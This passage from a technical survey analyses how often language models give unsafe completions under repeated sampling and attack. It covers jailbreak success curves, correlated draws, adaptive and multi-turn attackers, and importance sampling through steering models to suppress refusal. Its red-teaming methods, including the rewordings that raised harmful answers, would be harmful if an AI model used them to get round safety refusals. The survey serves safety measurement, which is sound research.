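Biroli attributes the exponential part of the curve to the limited number of requests in a test. Any finite set of requests with rates above zero has a lowest rate. Once N is large enough for all the other requests to have broken, only the hardest one still matters. If there are R requests and the hardest has rate p_min, the unbroken share is then about

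(1-p_min)^N / R,

which is a pure exponential. It is also the formula of Halder and colleagues with ν = 0 and C = 1/R. The mathematics is common ground. The disagreement is over whether the floor belongs to the model under attack, and would remain in a much larger set of requests, or is only the lowest rate that happened to be in the sample.

Biroli tested this by drawing random subsets of his 400 requests. Each subset's unbroken share followed the log-normal curve until it depended mostly on the hardest request, and then it fell exponentially. The exponential fall began at a larger N in larger subsets, as expected if the size of the test set causes it.

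This shows that a finite test set can produce the effect, but the demonstration relies on unreliable labels. The exponential appeared with Granite Guardian's labels on the 3-billion-parameter model, where the hardest request had a measured rate of almost 1%. Human reviewers had found that nearly all of this judge's flags on the hardest requests were wrong, so that rate was mostly the judge's error rate. With the HarmBench classifier's labels, the fitted model predicts the change to an exponential at about 20,000 attempts, beyond the end of the experiment.

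Biroli did not reanalyze the data from Halder and colleagues, who saw the exponential only when they added attack text. Both explanations fit that finding. A true floor created by the attack would produce it. But an attack that raises every request's rate also raises the lowest rate in the test set, so the finite-set effect can appear after fewer draws. The same reasoning could explain why a weaker model showed the exponential and a stronger one did not. It also fits the Llama 3 8B exception, since that curve came from a set of 159 requests that were all jailbroken.

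A larger test could separate the two explanations. If the number of requests grew from 400 to 40,000 and the steep drop still began at the same N, a true floor would be the likely cause. If the drop began at a larger N, the likely cause would be the size of the original test set. The judge would need a very low error rate on the hardest requests, because otherwise the experiment would measure a floor created by the judge's errors.

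### Requests that never break

All three accounts describe requests that eventually produce an unsafe completion, but a request with p exactly zero never does. If a share z of the requests have p = 0, ASR@N can never exceed 1-z, however the other rates are distributed. If every rate is above zero, ASR@N tends to 100% as N grows, though getting close may take more draws than anyone could make.

Testing cannot show whether a request's rate of unsafe completions is zero or just very small. If a request produces no unsafe completions in 10,000 draws, that result favors a rate of zero over a rate of one in a million by odds of only 1.01 to 1.

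Even averaged over many requests, test results can fail to distinguish a rate of zero from a very small one. For example, two models might be tested on 400 requests and both break easily on 320 of them. On each of the other 80, model A's chance of breaking on each draw is exactly zero and model B's is one in 10 million. After 10,000 draws per request, there is a 92% chance that B has not broken on any of the 80, in which case the two models would look identical, with an ASR@N of 80%. After 100 million draws per request, A's ASR@N would still be 80%, while B's would be almost exactly 100%.

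The usual statistical estimate can hide this uncertainty. Milletarì and Kundu point out that if a task has no observed successes, its estimated success probability is zero for any number of attempts up to the number tested. The estimated standard error is also zero. A report could then list such a request as having no risk and no margin of error, although the test establishes neither.

Schaeffer and colleagues describe the same limit on what a test can measure. With n samples per request, a test cannot distinguish rates between zero and 1/n. It gives only the number of requests in that range, and a fitted curve determines how their rates are distributed within it. The long-run prediction therefore depends on the choice of curve. Beta and log-normal distributions give no request a rate of exactly zero, so a fit with either one implies that ASR@N tends to 100%, whatever the data. Halder and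 colleagues' general formula does allow for unbreakable requests. If p_min and ν are both zero, the unbroken share levels off at C.

Estimates of how safe a typical request is also depend on how unbroken requests are treated. Biroli treats them as having low but unknown rates of unsafe completions. When he instead fitted each request separately and dropped those with too few unsafe completions to fit, the typical rate for Llama-3.1-8B was about 13%, compared with 6% when he kept them. Keeping them is better, but it does not test whether any of their rates are zero.

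Many requests never get a flagged completion when the judging is strict. When Biroli required both judges to agree, 43 of the 400 requests to the larger Qwen model never got one in 10,000 attempts, slightly more than for the smaller model. In another test, he sent the smaller model 200 HarmBench requests, 1,950 times each, and 135 never got a flagged completion under the same rule. The log-normal, Beta and power-law fits predicted that share almost equally well, so the data gave little reason to prefer any of them, even though they imply very different results at a billion attempts.

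More draws can lower the upper limit on p but can never bring it to zero. Any argument that p is zero has to rest on knowledge of how the system works, such as its truncation settings or filters. Without that knowledge, a test in which 10% of requests produced no unsafe completion in 10,000 attempts is compatible with an eventual ASR@N anywhere from 90% to 100%.

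## When are repeated draws not independent?

Even for a single request, the formula 1-(1-p)^N is correct only if the draws are independent. Dependence between draws can make the chance of at least one unsafe completion much lower or much higher than the formula gives. For example, reusing a random seed can lower it, and an attacker who learns from refusals can raise it.

### What makes draws independent

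Draws are *conditionally independent* if, given the prompt, the settings and any other conditions they share, the result of one draw carries no information about the others. A tester who does not know p still learns a little about it from every completion, even when the draws are conditionally independent.

Separate calls to a model are very nearly independent if they use the same prompt, fresh random numbers and no shared memory. The model's parameters do not change while it answers, so one call cannot affect the next.

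In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) tested whether a problem's success rate varied between sessions by more than chance would explain. They used public records of a small Llama model attempting 500 mathematics problems, 256 times each in each of five sessions. The correlation between attempts at the same problem was about 0.0007, where 0 means no link and 1 means that all attempts in a session succeed or fail together. If unsafe completions had the same correlation, 100 draws at an average rate of 1% would have about a 62.2% chance of producing at least one, compared with 63.4% under full independence. The records concern correct answers, not harmful ones, but the sampling procedure is the same.

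*LLMs as Implicit Imputers* (2026) collected ten answers per question with ten separate calls, despite the higher cost, because asking for several completions in one call might make them more alike. This precaution should make little difference if the service gives each completion its own random numbers.

### The widest possible range

Some limits hold however the draws affect one another. If draw i has rate p_i, then

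largest p_i ≤ at-least-one probability ≤ the smaller of 1 and (p_1 + p_2 + ... + p_N).

The lower limit holds because an unsafe completion on the riskiest draw is enough by itself. The upper limit, the union bound, holds because adding the rates counts a run with several unsafe completions more than once, so the sum is either exact or too high.

For p = 1% and N = 100, the chance of at least one unsafe completion can range from 1% to 100%, depending on how the draws are related. If they are independent, it is 63%. If all 100 draws are copies of a single completion, it is 1%. If exactly one of the 100 draws, chosen at random, is always unsafe, it is 100%, even though each draw still has a 1% chance of being unsafe.

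The limits barely narrow down the chance of at least one unsafe completion when Np is near 1. When Np is small, the upper limit is low enough that a developer can ignore whether the draws are independent.

### Hidden conditions that draws share

Suppose all the draws share a condition hidden from the tester, such as which version of a model is running. Let r be the rate of unsafe completions under that condition, with an average of p over the possible conditions. The chance that two draws are both unsafe is the average of r², which equals p² plus the variance of r. Independent draws would give p² alone. Variance cannot be negative, so the shared condition makes the draws positively correlated, or leaves them uncorrelated if r is the same under every condition.

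The correlation lowers the chance of at least one unsafe completion. If the unsafe rate r varies with mean p, the chance that all N draws are safe is the average of (1-r)^N, which is at least (1-p)^N by Jensen's inequality. For the same reason, ASR@N grows more slowly when requests have different unsafe rates.

Model updates are a realistic example, since companies often change the model behind a name without changing the name. Jordan (2026) tested nine commercial models in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* and warns that eight of the nine names do not refer to a fixed version, so anyone who repeats the tests will measure whatever version is running by then.

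An update does not always reduce the risk below what the formula gives. Suppose the old version of a model has a rate of 0.02% and the new one a rate of zero. If the company switches halfway through 10,000 draws, the chance of at least one unsafe completion is 63%, the same as for a constant rate of 0.01%. But if there is an even chance that the company switched before the first draw, and otherwise all the draws come from the old version, the average rate is still 0.01% but the chance falls to 43%. The chance is lower because the draws all come from the same version, which makes their outcomes correlated.

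Repeated draws are also not independent when a filter always gives the same verdict on the same prompt. Suppose a filter blocks nine out of ten prompts of a certain kind, and the model answers the rest unsafely 1% of the time, for an average rate of 0.1%. A thousand draws on one randomly chosen prompt of this kind have a 10% chance of producing an unsafe completion. If the filter instead decided at random on each draw, with a 90% chance of blocking, the chance would be 63%.

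### Several draws from each altered prompt

Hidden conditions can also apply to only some draws. Suppose an attacker alters a request at random, and one altered prompt in ten produces unsafe completions at a rate of 10% while the rest produce none, so the average rate is 1%. For 10 altered prompts with 10 draws from each, the calculation follows Biroli's general formula for attacks of this kind and has three steps.

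1. A vulnerable prompt produces at least one unsafe completion in ten draws with probability 1-0.9^10, or 65.1%.
2. Only one altered prompt in ten is vulnerable, so ten draws from a randomly altered prompt succeed with probability 6.51%.
3. The ten altered prompts are independent of one another, so the overall chance is 1-(1-0.0651)^10, or 49%.

With 100 altered prompts and one draw from each, every draw has an independent 1% chance of being unsafe, and the chance of at least one unsafe completion is the usual 63%. The table shows other ways to divide 100 draws among prompts.

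| Altered prompts | Draws from each | Chance of at least one unsafe completion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10.0% |
| 5 | 20 | 36.9% |
| 10 | 10 | 49.0% |
| 20 | 5 | 56.7% |
| 50 | 2 | 61.7% |
| 100 | 1 | 63.4% |

Even a correlation of 0.09 between two draws from the same altered prompt is enough to cut the chance of at least one unsafe completion from 63% to 49% when each prompt gets ten draws. This happens because each safe completion is evidence that the prompt is not vulnerable. After ten safe completions from one altered prompt, the chance that the prompt is vulnerable has dropped from 10% to 3.7%, so the next draw has a 0.37% chance of being unsafe instead of 1%.

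Replacing N with an effective number of independent draws does not properly correct 1-(1-p)^N for correlation. Statisticians often calculate the effective number as n/(1+(n-1)c), where n is the number of correlated draws and c is the correlation. Ten draws from one altered prompt then count as 5.5, and all 100 draws count as 55. Using 55 as N gives 42.5%, which is too low. As Bay and Yearick explain, the effective number measures how precisely the draws estimate an average rate. The chance of at least one success has to be calculated separately because it depends on the whole distribution of rates.

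### Copies that look like separate draws

Some draws are identical because the software reuses a random seed, which produces the same random numbers each time. vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, has a default seed of 0, so separate runs can repeat the same results even at temperatures above zero. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar feature in another program, SGLang, which lets users attach a seed to each request.

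Repeatable results are useful for finding bugs but can weaken a test for rare failures. A tester who runs the same 1,000-draw script ten times may get the same 1,000 draws each time instead of 10,000 independent ones. At p = 0.01%, the chance of seeing at least one unsafe completion would then be 9.5%, not 63%.

Caches cause the same problem. A cache stores the answer to a call and returns it when an identical call arrives, which saves money but produces no new draw. Inspect, a testing tool from the UK AI Security Institute, avoids this by including the repetition number in each stored answer's label, so the tenth repetition of a prompt cannot receive the answer stored for the first.

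These mistakes are easy to miss because each copy is a real answer from the model. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Depth, Not Breadth* that supposedly separate draws in their own experiment were copies of one attempt. They recommend counting distinct responses as a check.

A low count of distinct completions is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove an error, because independent draws can produce the same short refusal many times. Draws can also differ in wording and still share a hidden condition, so a high count doesn't prove that they are independent.

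Multiple answers requested in one call are not independent draws. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) examined lists of 20 random samples that a model wrote in a single completion. For a fair coin, the model tended to alternate heads and tails. Across ten such lists for each task, the items came in nearly the same order, with correlations of at least 0.96. The model was constructing a sequence that looked right, so a list of 20 answers counts as one draw.

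### Variation at temperature 0

At temperature 0, sampling adds no randomness, so any variation between answers comes from another source, which the draws may share.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports an experiment in which Qwen3-235B, a large open model, was asked to describe the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. From the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

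The completions differed because the load on the server changed the size of the batches it processed, which changed the rounding. When the researchers switched to software whose results do not depend on batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical. On a speed test, an unoptimized version of this software took about twice as long as the standard software, and an improved version took 60% longer than the standard.

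The answer depended on the load, which tends to persist, so eight unusual answers in 1,000 do not imply a 0.8% chance on every draw. Draws made in the same quiet hour might all give the same answer, while draws in a busy hour might give different ones. The formula would then overstate the benefit of making many draws close together, though the experiment did not measure the size of this effect.

Some apparent variation at temperature 0 comes from the judge. In Larsen's tests, the labels for 81 requests to Qwen2.5-7B changed across five runs at that setting, and at least nine of those changes came from the judge's errors or inconsistencies alone.

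Rounding also affects sampling at higher temperatures, but it matters less there. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) notes that identical requests to commercial models return slightly different token probabilities, partly because successive requests may go to different processors. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that this noise has a negligible effect on probabilities close to 0 or 1 but a significant one on those between 0.2 and 0.8. The rate of an unsafe completion should therefore be almost the same on every draw if the completion depends on one very improbable token, but it could vary more if the completion depends on a long series of fairly even choices.

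### Similar answers can still be independent

Repeated answers from one model often resemble each other. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that models reuse whole phrases when they answer the same open-ended question again, and that different models often converge on the same ideas. On average, the 50 most similar answers to a question came from about eight of the 25 models tested. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GPT-5.5, which keeps answering "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked for a random city.

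Draws can produce repetitive answers and still be independent. A loaded die that lands on six 90% of the time gives mostly sixes, but each throw is independent of the last. In Bay and Yearick's mathematics data, the 256 answers to a typical problem were only as varied as about 13 equally common answers, even though the correlation between attempts was close to zero.

The amount of repetition is also in dispute. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) points out that answers to the same question naturally overlap. Between 20% and 32% of answer pairs that expressed different ideas still scored above 0.8, the original study's similarity threshold. When models wrote metaphors about time, one image dominated, but many rarer ones also appeared.

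A model can give nearly the same refusal thousands of times and still have a small, independent chance of producing an unsafe completion on each draw. Low variety among the samples may mean that p is low, but it doesn't justify replacing N with a smaller number.

Raising the temperature does not necessarily bring out rare answers. Banayeeanzade and colleagues studied 14 models and found that a higher temperature shifts much of the probability to nonsensical continuations before it recovers many of the sensible ones that the models rarely produce. They used harmless tasks, so they did not test whether unsafe completions follow the same pattern.

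### When earlier results change the odds

An attacker who reads each refusal and revises the next attempt creates a different kind of dependence. A version of the formula still works. Let h_k be the chance that draw k is unsafe if all the draws before it were safe. Then the at-least-one probability is exactly

1 - (1-h_1)(1-h_2)...(1-h_N),

whatever the dependence between draws. With independent draws, h_k is simply the rate of draw k.

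Learning can raise h_k with each failure. Suppose exactly one of 100 approaches works, and an attacker doesn't know which. Picking one at random each time, with repeats allowed, gives a 1% chance of success per attempt and a 63% chance over 100 attempts. An attacker who never repeats a failed approach is certain to succeed within 100 attempts, and has a 50% chance of succeeding within 50, compared with 39% when repeats are allowed. Before the first attempt, each of the 100 attempts has a 1% chance of being the successful one, so the chance of success without repeats equals the union bound.

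Real attackers have less clear information. A refusal may be bad luck rather than a sign that the approach is useless, so an attacker who abandons the approach too early can do worse than one who repeats it. A service that suspends accounts after several refusals would also push h_k toward zero.

The risk can therefore approach certainty even when draws are not independent. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *TRACE* that if h_k never falls below some minimum p_min, the chance of at least one unsafe completion is at least 1-(1-p_min)^N. The proof replaces each factor 1-h_k with 1-p_min, which is at least as large. A steady fall in h_k can stop the risk from approaching 1. If h_k is 1% divided by k², for example, the chance of an unsafe completion never exceeds 1.7%, however many draws there are.

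Most theories of repeated sampling leave out attackers who learn from earlier attempts. Biroli's, for example, covers only random alterations that ignore earlier results. Davidov and colleagues, who study the number of draws before the first unsafe completion, make a weaker assumption. Their statistical guarantee allows any dependence between draws on the same prompt, including dependence caused by tools that change or become unavailable during a series of attempts, but it requires the prompts to be independent draws from one population.

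Published results make it hard to tell how much attackers gain by learning from earlier attempts, because the easiest requests succeed early and leave the harder ones for later. The success rate can therefore fall in later attempts even while attackers are improving.

### The turns of a conversation

Each reply in a conversation is a draw, but the prompt changes every turn because the model's input includes everything said so far. The draws are therefore unlikely to be independent or to share the same p.

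The union bound still applies when draws are not independent. Li and colleagues use it to show that the chance of at least one unsafe reply is at most the sum of the chances at each turn, provided each chance is averaged over the conversations that actually lead to that turn. If the average is 0.5% at every turn, a 20-turn conversation has at most a 10% chance of containing an unsafe reply.

The true probability of at least one unsafe reply could be much lower, since unsafe replies may cluster within conversations. In 20-turn conversations, an average of 0.1 unsafe replies per conversation could mean that 10% of conversations contain exactly one, or that 0.5% go wrong at the first turn and stay wrong for all 20. The probability of at least one unsafe reply is 10% in the first case and 0.5% in the second.

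Single-question tests cannot supply the rates that the bound needs. Li and colleagues proved this by constructing two models that behave identically on every training prompt but differ in longer conversations, where one gives an unsafe reply at every turn and the other never does. They also set out conditions under which single-question training would reduce risk in conversations, and developed a training method based on this idea. Across five models and seven multi-turn attacks, the average attack success rate was 29.0% with their method, compared with 52.8% with earlier methods. The experiments provide more support for the method than for the theory, because Li and colleagues did not estimate the quantities in their theorem.

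Jordan's experiment shows that an earlier exchange can greatly change how likely a model is to answer a request. Each model first received an extreme request for a negative opinion about a type of institution, which it usually refused, and then a milder version. Claude Opus 5 answered the milder request 29.3% of the time when it came first and 65.8% of the time after the extreme one. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rate fell from 24.7% to 1.7%. Using the first-turn rate to predict the second turn would have underestimated Claude's rate by a factor of more than two and overestimated Gemini's by a factor of about 15.

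A harmless first question lowered the rate on all nine models by 4 to 35 percentage points, so even an ordinary conversation can change p. These requests were milder than those in most safety tests. A second experiment used requests that models had sometimes refused in public benchmarks. No model became significantly more willing to answer after refusing a larger request, and Opus 5 became less willing.

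Jordan cites work by Singhania and colleagues (2025) in which attacks succeeded 54.7% of the time overall but only 6.6% of the time when the model's first reply was a refusal. The refusal may have made the model more cautious, or the model may have refused requests that were harder to attack successfully from the start. Simply comparing conversations that begin with a refusal to those that don't would therefore be misleading. Jordan separated the two explanations by sending the same request with and without the earlier exchange.

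## How can a rate too small to observe be estimated?

A test in which every draw is safe still sets an upper limit on p. But if p is far below one divided by the number of draws, estimating it requires other methods, most of which need access to the model's weights or token probabilities.

### A test with no failures

Suppose a tester makes n independent draws from one prompt and none is unsafe. The chance of such a clean test is (1-p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives

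p = 1 - 0.05^(1/n).

If n draws produce no unsafe completions, the 95% upper limit on p is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about -3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 10,000 draws with no unsafe completions, the limit is 0.03%. If p were higher than that, fewer than one in 20 tests of that size would produce no unsafe completions.

The limit still allows a high risk over many draws. If p were exactly 0.03%, the next 10,000 draws would have a 95% chance of including at least one unsafe completion, because the chance that they are all safe is again 5%.

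The upper limit is a pessimistic value for p, not a best guess. A best guess requires a prior, which is an assumption about how likely the different rates were before the test. With a uniform prior, every rate from 0 to 1 starts out equally likely. After n clean draws, the density of p is (n+1)(1-p)^n, and the chance that m more draws are all safe is

(n+1) / (n+m+1).

With m = n this is just over half, so the chance of at least one unsafe completion in the next n draws is about 50%.

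A uniform prior is strange for a safety-tuned model, since it treats a rate near 90% as no less likely than one near zero. The Jeffreys prior, a common alternative that puts more weight near 0 and 1, gives about 29% instead of the uniform prior's 50%. A tester who starts with an even chance that p is exactly zero, and a uniform prior otherwise, gets 0.005% after 10,000 clean draws. The data are the same in all three cases, so the differences come mostly from what the tester believed beforehand.

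Showing with 95% confidence that p is below one in a million takes about 3 million draws on a single prompt, none of them unsafe. Pooling prompts requires fewer draws per prompt but only bounds their average rate. If 300 prompts each get 10,000 draws and none is unsafe, the average rate over those prompts is below one in a million with 95% confidence, but one of them could still have a rate of 0.01%.

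### When some draws are unsafe

If x of the n draws are unsafe, the natural estimate of p is x/n. For a margin of error, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, use an interval that the statisticians Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. The lower limit p_L is the rate at which x or more unsafe draws would have a probability of only 2.5%. The upper limit p_U is the rate at which x or fewer would have a probability of 2.5%. Writing C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k items from n, the limits solve

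- sum over k from x to n of C(n, k) p_L^k (1-p_L)^(n-k) = 0.025
- sum over k from 0 to x of C(n, k) p_U^k (1-p_U)^(n-k) = 0.025

The interval is called exact because it uses the binomial distribution instead of a bell-curve approximation. It contains the true rate at least 95% of the time if the tester fixes n in advance.

| Unsafe completions in 10,000 draws | Estimate of p | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
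| 0 | 0 | 0 to 0.037% |
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.0003% to 0.056% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.048% to 0.18% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.81% to 1.2% |

The upper limit in the first row is about 3.7/n instead of 3/n because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error at each end. Angell and colleagues give the interval in the third row to show how imprecise their own 10,000-draw estimates are, but their paper misprints the upper limit as 0.018%, which is below the estimate.

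With a single unsafe completion, the two ends of the confidence interval differ by a factor of about 220. The standard error falls to about 10% of the estimate after 100 unsafe completions, which take about 100/p draws to observe. At p = 0.01%, that is a million draws for one prompt.

### Reusing stored draws

A tester often wants the at-least-one probability at several values of N. Running a separate test for each is unnecessary. If k of M stored draws were unsafe, the chance of at least one unsafe completion in N draws, for any N up to M, can be estimated as

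1 - C(M-k, N) / C(M, N).

This is the share of all possible sets of N stored draws that contain at least one of the k unsafe ones. The estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over many repetitions of the test. Any particular set consists of N independent draws, so all of them are safe with probability (1-p)^N, and averaging over sets doesn't change that.

The more obvious method, substituting k/M for p in 1-(1-p)^N, gives an estimate that is too low on average because the formula is concave in p. With 2 unsafe completions among 100 stored draws and N = 50, this method gives 64%, while the unbiased estimate is 75%.

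The estimate is unbiased but can be imprecise. When N = M there is only one set to choose, so the estimate is 100% if any draw was unsafe and 0% otherwise. Estimates for different N also share the same draws, as Kazdan and colleagues point out, so their errors are correlated and a smooth curve through them is weaker evidence than it looks. The estimator also assumes fresh draws at a fixed rate, so it does not cover attackers who adapt, and it is undefined for N above M, where a forecast is needed instead.

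### Drawing from a less safe model

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, a five-step method that makes unsafe completions more common during the test and then corrects for the increase.

1. Build a *proposal model*, a version of the target model that is more likely to give unsafe completions.
2. Draw completions from the proposal model.
3. Have the judge label each one.
4. Give each unsafe completion a weight, equal to its probability under the target model divided by its probability under the proposal model. Safe completions count as zero.
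5. Average over all the draws.

The correction works because the proposal model's probabilities cancel. A completion that the proposal model produces with probability b, and the target model with probability a, contributes b × (a/b) = a to the expected average. Summing these contributions over all unsafe completions gives p. This requires only that the proposal model can produce every unsafe completion that the target model can.

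In a small example, a target model can give three completions: a refusal and two unsafe answers, A and B. The probability p that it gives an unsafe answer is 0.01%. The table shows two possible proposal models.

| Completion | Target model | Good proposal | Weight | Poor proposal | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 99.99% | 50% | counts as 0 | 50% | counts as 0 |
| Unsafe answer A | 0.002% | 10% | 0.0002 | 49.99% | 0.00004 |
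| Unsafe answer B | 0.008% | 40% | 0.0002 | 0.01% | 0.8 |

Suppose 100 draws from the good proposal model give 52 refusals, 9 of answer A and 39 of answer B. The estimate is 48 × 0.0002 / 100, or 0.0096%, close to the true 0.01%. Its standard error is about 10% of p. Plain sampling would need a million draws to match that precision, and 100 plain draws from the target model would have a 99% chance of producing no unsafe completion.

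The poor proposal model produces just as many unsafe completions, but it almost never produces B, which accounts for four fifths of the target model's risk. In 99% of tests with 100 draws, B does not appear and the estimate is about 0.002%, a fifth of the true rate. In the other 1%, B usually appears once and the estimate jumps to about 0.8%, or 80 times the true rate. The estimates average out to the true rate over many tests, even though almost every one is badly wrong. The problem would not show in the observed weights, because until B appears they are as even as those from the good model.

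### How well importance sampling works on real models

Angell and colleagues build their proposal models by activation steering, which changes a model's internal signals while it runs. They average the signals for 128 harmful requests and for 128 harmless ones, and use the difference between the averages to find a direction associated with refusal. Removing part of the signals' component along that direction makes the model more likely to answer. Unsafe completions stay rare if they remove too little, but if they remove too much, the model writes answers that the target model would hardly ever write.

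Two adjustments keep the proposal close to the target. The first mixes the two models' probabilities at each token. The second uses the steered model for only the first part of an answer, then switches to the target model. After the switch, the proposal and the target give the same probabilities, so the later tokens cancel out of the weight. The researchers chose the settings on 10% of the StrongREJECT requests and used the same settings for every request.

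For most requests, 1,000 draws from the proposal model gave about the same estimate as 10,000 plain draws. Angell and colleagues report needing 10 to 20 times fewer draws than plain sampling overall, and say that 500 are enough to estimate rates of around 0.01%. At that rate, 500 plain draws would have a 95% chance of producing nothing unsafe.

The comparison is weakest for the rarest unsafe completions. At a rate of 0.01%, 10,000 plain draws produce one unsafe completion on average and none 37% of the time, so they are a poor check on another method. The main comparison also left out requests for which the plain draws found no unsafe completions. The agreement is therefore weak evidence for the accuracy of the smallest estimates, such as the 5 in a trillion for Phi-4 on the request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender.

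An estimate that small may also matter little in practice, because it applies to only one wording of the request. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, reword each of 309 requests in 25 ways, without trying to get around safeguards. One rewording of the same request to Phi-4, using "belittle" instead of "make someone feel inferior", had an estimated rate of 0.15%, about 300 million times higher than the original's.

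Choosing the highest of 25 noisy estimates tends to exaggerate such differences, but plain sampling confirmed the general pattern. In 100 draws for each of 100 requests, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the requests in their original wording and 61% in their worst rewording. For Phi-4, the share rose from 5% to 31%.

### Finding a better proposal model

A poor proposal model is a bigger problem with real completions, because each weight is the product of one ratio per token and small differences accumulate. If the target model gives each token of a 200-token answer 1.02 times the probability that the proposal model does, the answer's weight is about 52.

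Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call the failure to cover likely unsafe completions *under-coverage*. They also object that Angell and colleagues' method needs examples of the behavior, which may be hard to get if the behavior is rare. Their own method needs no examples. It trains a copy of the model toward the rare event, using a score that improves gradually as the copy gets closer. A penalty keeps the copy near the original and adjusts automatically when the weights become uneven.

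The method was tested on more than 300 events with independently estimated probabilities, some as low as one in a billion. For one family of events with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 10 million, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, including the computation used for training. With 128 draws from GPT-2 per estimate, the 95th-percentile error for events rarer than one in 10 million averaged a factor of about 16, which is rough but enough to distinguish one in a billion from one in a million. However, the models had at most 2.6 billion parameters, and events chosen because their probabilities can be checked may be simpler than a harmful answer from a safety-tuned model.

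*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes another approach, which needs no proposal model. The original model generates many answers in parallel, pausing at intervals. At each pause, the method uses the model's internal signals to group the partial answers by how likely they seem to become unsafe. It then copies answers in sparsely filled groups and drops some from crowded ones. Each group keeps its total weight, so if a group's only partial answer has a weight of 1% and is split into ten copies, each copy carries 0.1%. The estimate of p is the total weight of the unsafe finished answers.

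Liu and colleagues prove that this estimate is unbiased for any grouping, and that bad grouping only makes it less precise. The same answers can also be judged again if the definition of "unsafe" changes, whereas a proposal model built for one definition may miss completions that matter under another. But copies of the same partial answer share its opening, so a thousand finished answers may carry much less information than a thousand independent ones.

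Both methods, as tested, need access to the model's internals, which outsiders rarely have for commercial models. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) offers an alternative that needs only prompts and responses. The method defines a series of increasingly severe events and writes the small probability of the last one as a product of larger probabilities. If 10% of samples reach the first level, 10% of those reach the second, and so on for four levels, the final event has a probability of 0.01%, but the tester never estimates a probability below 10%. However, the method varies the prompt, so it estimates how often the behavior occurs across a range of prompts, not p for a single prompt.

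### Predicting the wait for the first failure

Davidov and colleagues estimate the time-to-unsafe-sampling, which is the number of draws until the first unsafe completion, instead of p. Many prompts never produce an unsafe completion during a test. If the tester stops after 500 safe draws, the prompt's time is known only to be more than 500. Medical researchers have the same problem with patients still alive when a trial ends, and they call such data *censored*. Recording the time as 500 would make the prompt look too dangerous, and recording it as infinite would make it look too safe.

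Their method produces a lower bound for each new prompt, such as "at least 200 draws", designed to be correct for 90% of prompts. It works in four steps.

1. Draw many completions for a set of training prompts, and train a model to predict from a prompt's text how long the wait is likely to be.
2. For a separate set of calibration prompts, decide how many draws each may get before making any. Some prompts, chosen at random, get none, so that the others can have more.
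3. Draw completions for each remaining prompt until one is unsafe or the limit is reached.
4. Use the results to estimate how often the predicted bounds are too high, and choose the highest bounds that are wrong for at most 10% of prompts.

In step 4, each tested prompt also represents similar prompts that got no draws. If a prompt had a one in four chance of being tested, it counts four times. After calibration, a new prompt needs no draws because the predictor gives its bound.

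The guarantee holds even if draws on the same prompt are dependent, but new prompts must come from the same population as the calibration prompts, and their draws must be generated in the same way. Bounds calibrated on ordinary repetition therefore would not apply to an attacker who rewrites the request after each refusal. The limits on draws also must not depend on the results, so a tester can't give a prompt more draws because its early answers looked suspicious.

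There is also a small allowance for unlucky calibration data. With n calibration prompts and no prompt counting more than γ times, the guaranteed share of correct bounds falls short of 90% by

square root of [(2γ² + 5) × ln(1/δ) / n],

where δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. In the main experiment n was about 19,900 and γ was 2. With δ = 5%, the guaranteed share is about 86%.

That experiment used 99,442 half-sentences from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection designed to measure toxic language. Llama 3.2 1B generated about 30 million completions, and an automated classifier labeled the toxic ones. The calibrated bounds were correct for close to 90% of prompts at every budget tested. The predictor's uncalibrated bounds were lower than necessary, and a simpler way of allocating the draws gave bounds that were wrong too often at small budgets.

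The bounds grew with the budget, but the settings capped them at twice the average number of draws per calibration prompt and kept them below 2,400. The method therefore reduces the sampling needed to test many prompts, but it doesn't reach rates far below those that the test can observe. A 90% bound is also well below the typical wait for an unsafe completion. If p were known to be exactly 0.01%, the best possible bound would be 1,054 draws, while the mean wait would be 10,000.

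The guarantee is an average over prompts, so it is of limited use for any particular prompt. It could hold even if the bounds were correct for every ordinary prompt and wrong for every dangerous one, as long as dangerous prompts made up no more than 10% of the total. Davidov and colleagues warn that a user can't pick out the prompts with the highest bounds and assume that 90% of those bounds are correct.

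### A lower limit that is certain

A model's possible answers form a tree. Each possible first token is a branch, each possible second token branches off from that, and so on. Nazeri and colleagues search this tree for unsafe text and add up the probabilities of the unsafe paths they find. The total can't exceed p, because p also includes any unsafe paths that the search has not reached.

Unlike a 95% interval, this lower limit has no sampling error, and further searching can only raise it. The search starts with partial answers that are fairly probable and whose internal signals resemble those of harmful responses. If these criteria guide the search poorly, the limit is lower but still valid.

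In one test, Llama 3.2 3B was asked for the ingredients of nitroglycerin for a bomb. With a budget of 1,000 tokens and a temperature of 1.0, the search gave a proven lower limit on p of about 1 in 2.4 million. Plain sampling with the same budget found nothing unsafe and gave a 95% upper limit of 5.2%. The two limits differ by a factor of about 120,000. For Phi-4 and a similar request, the proven lower limit was only about 3 in 100 trillion. This shows that p is above zero, but it doesn't rule out a p so small that nobody could ever get the model to answer in practice.

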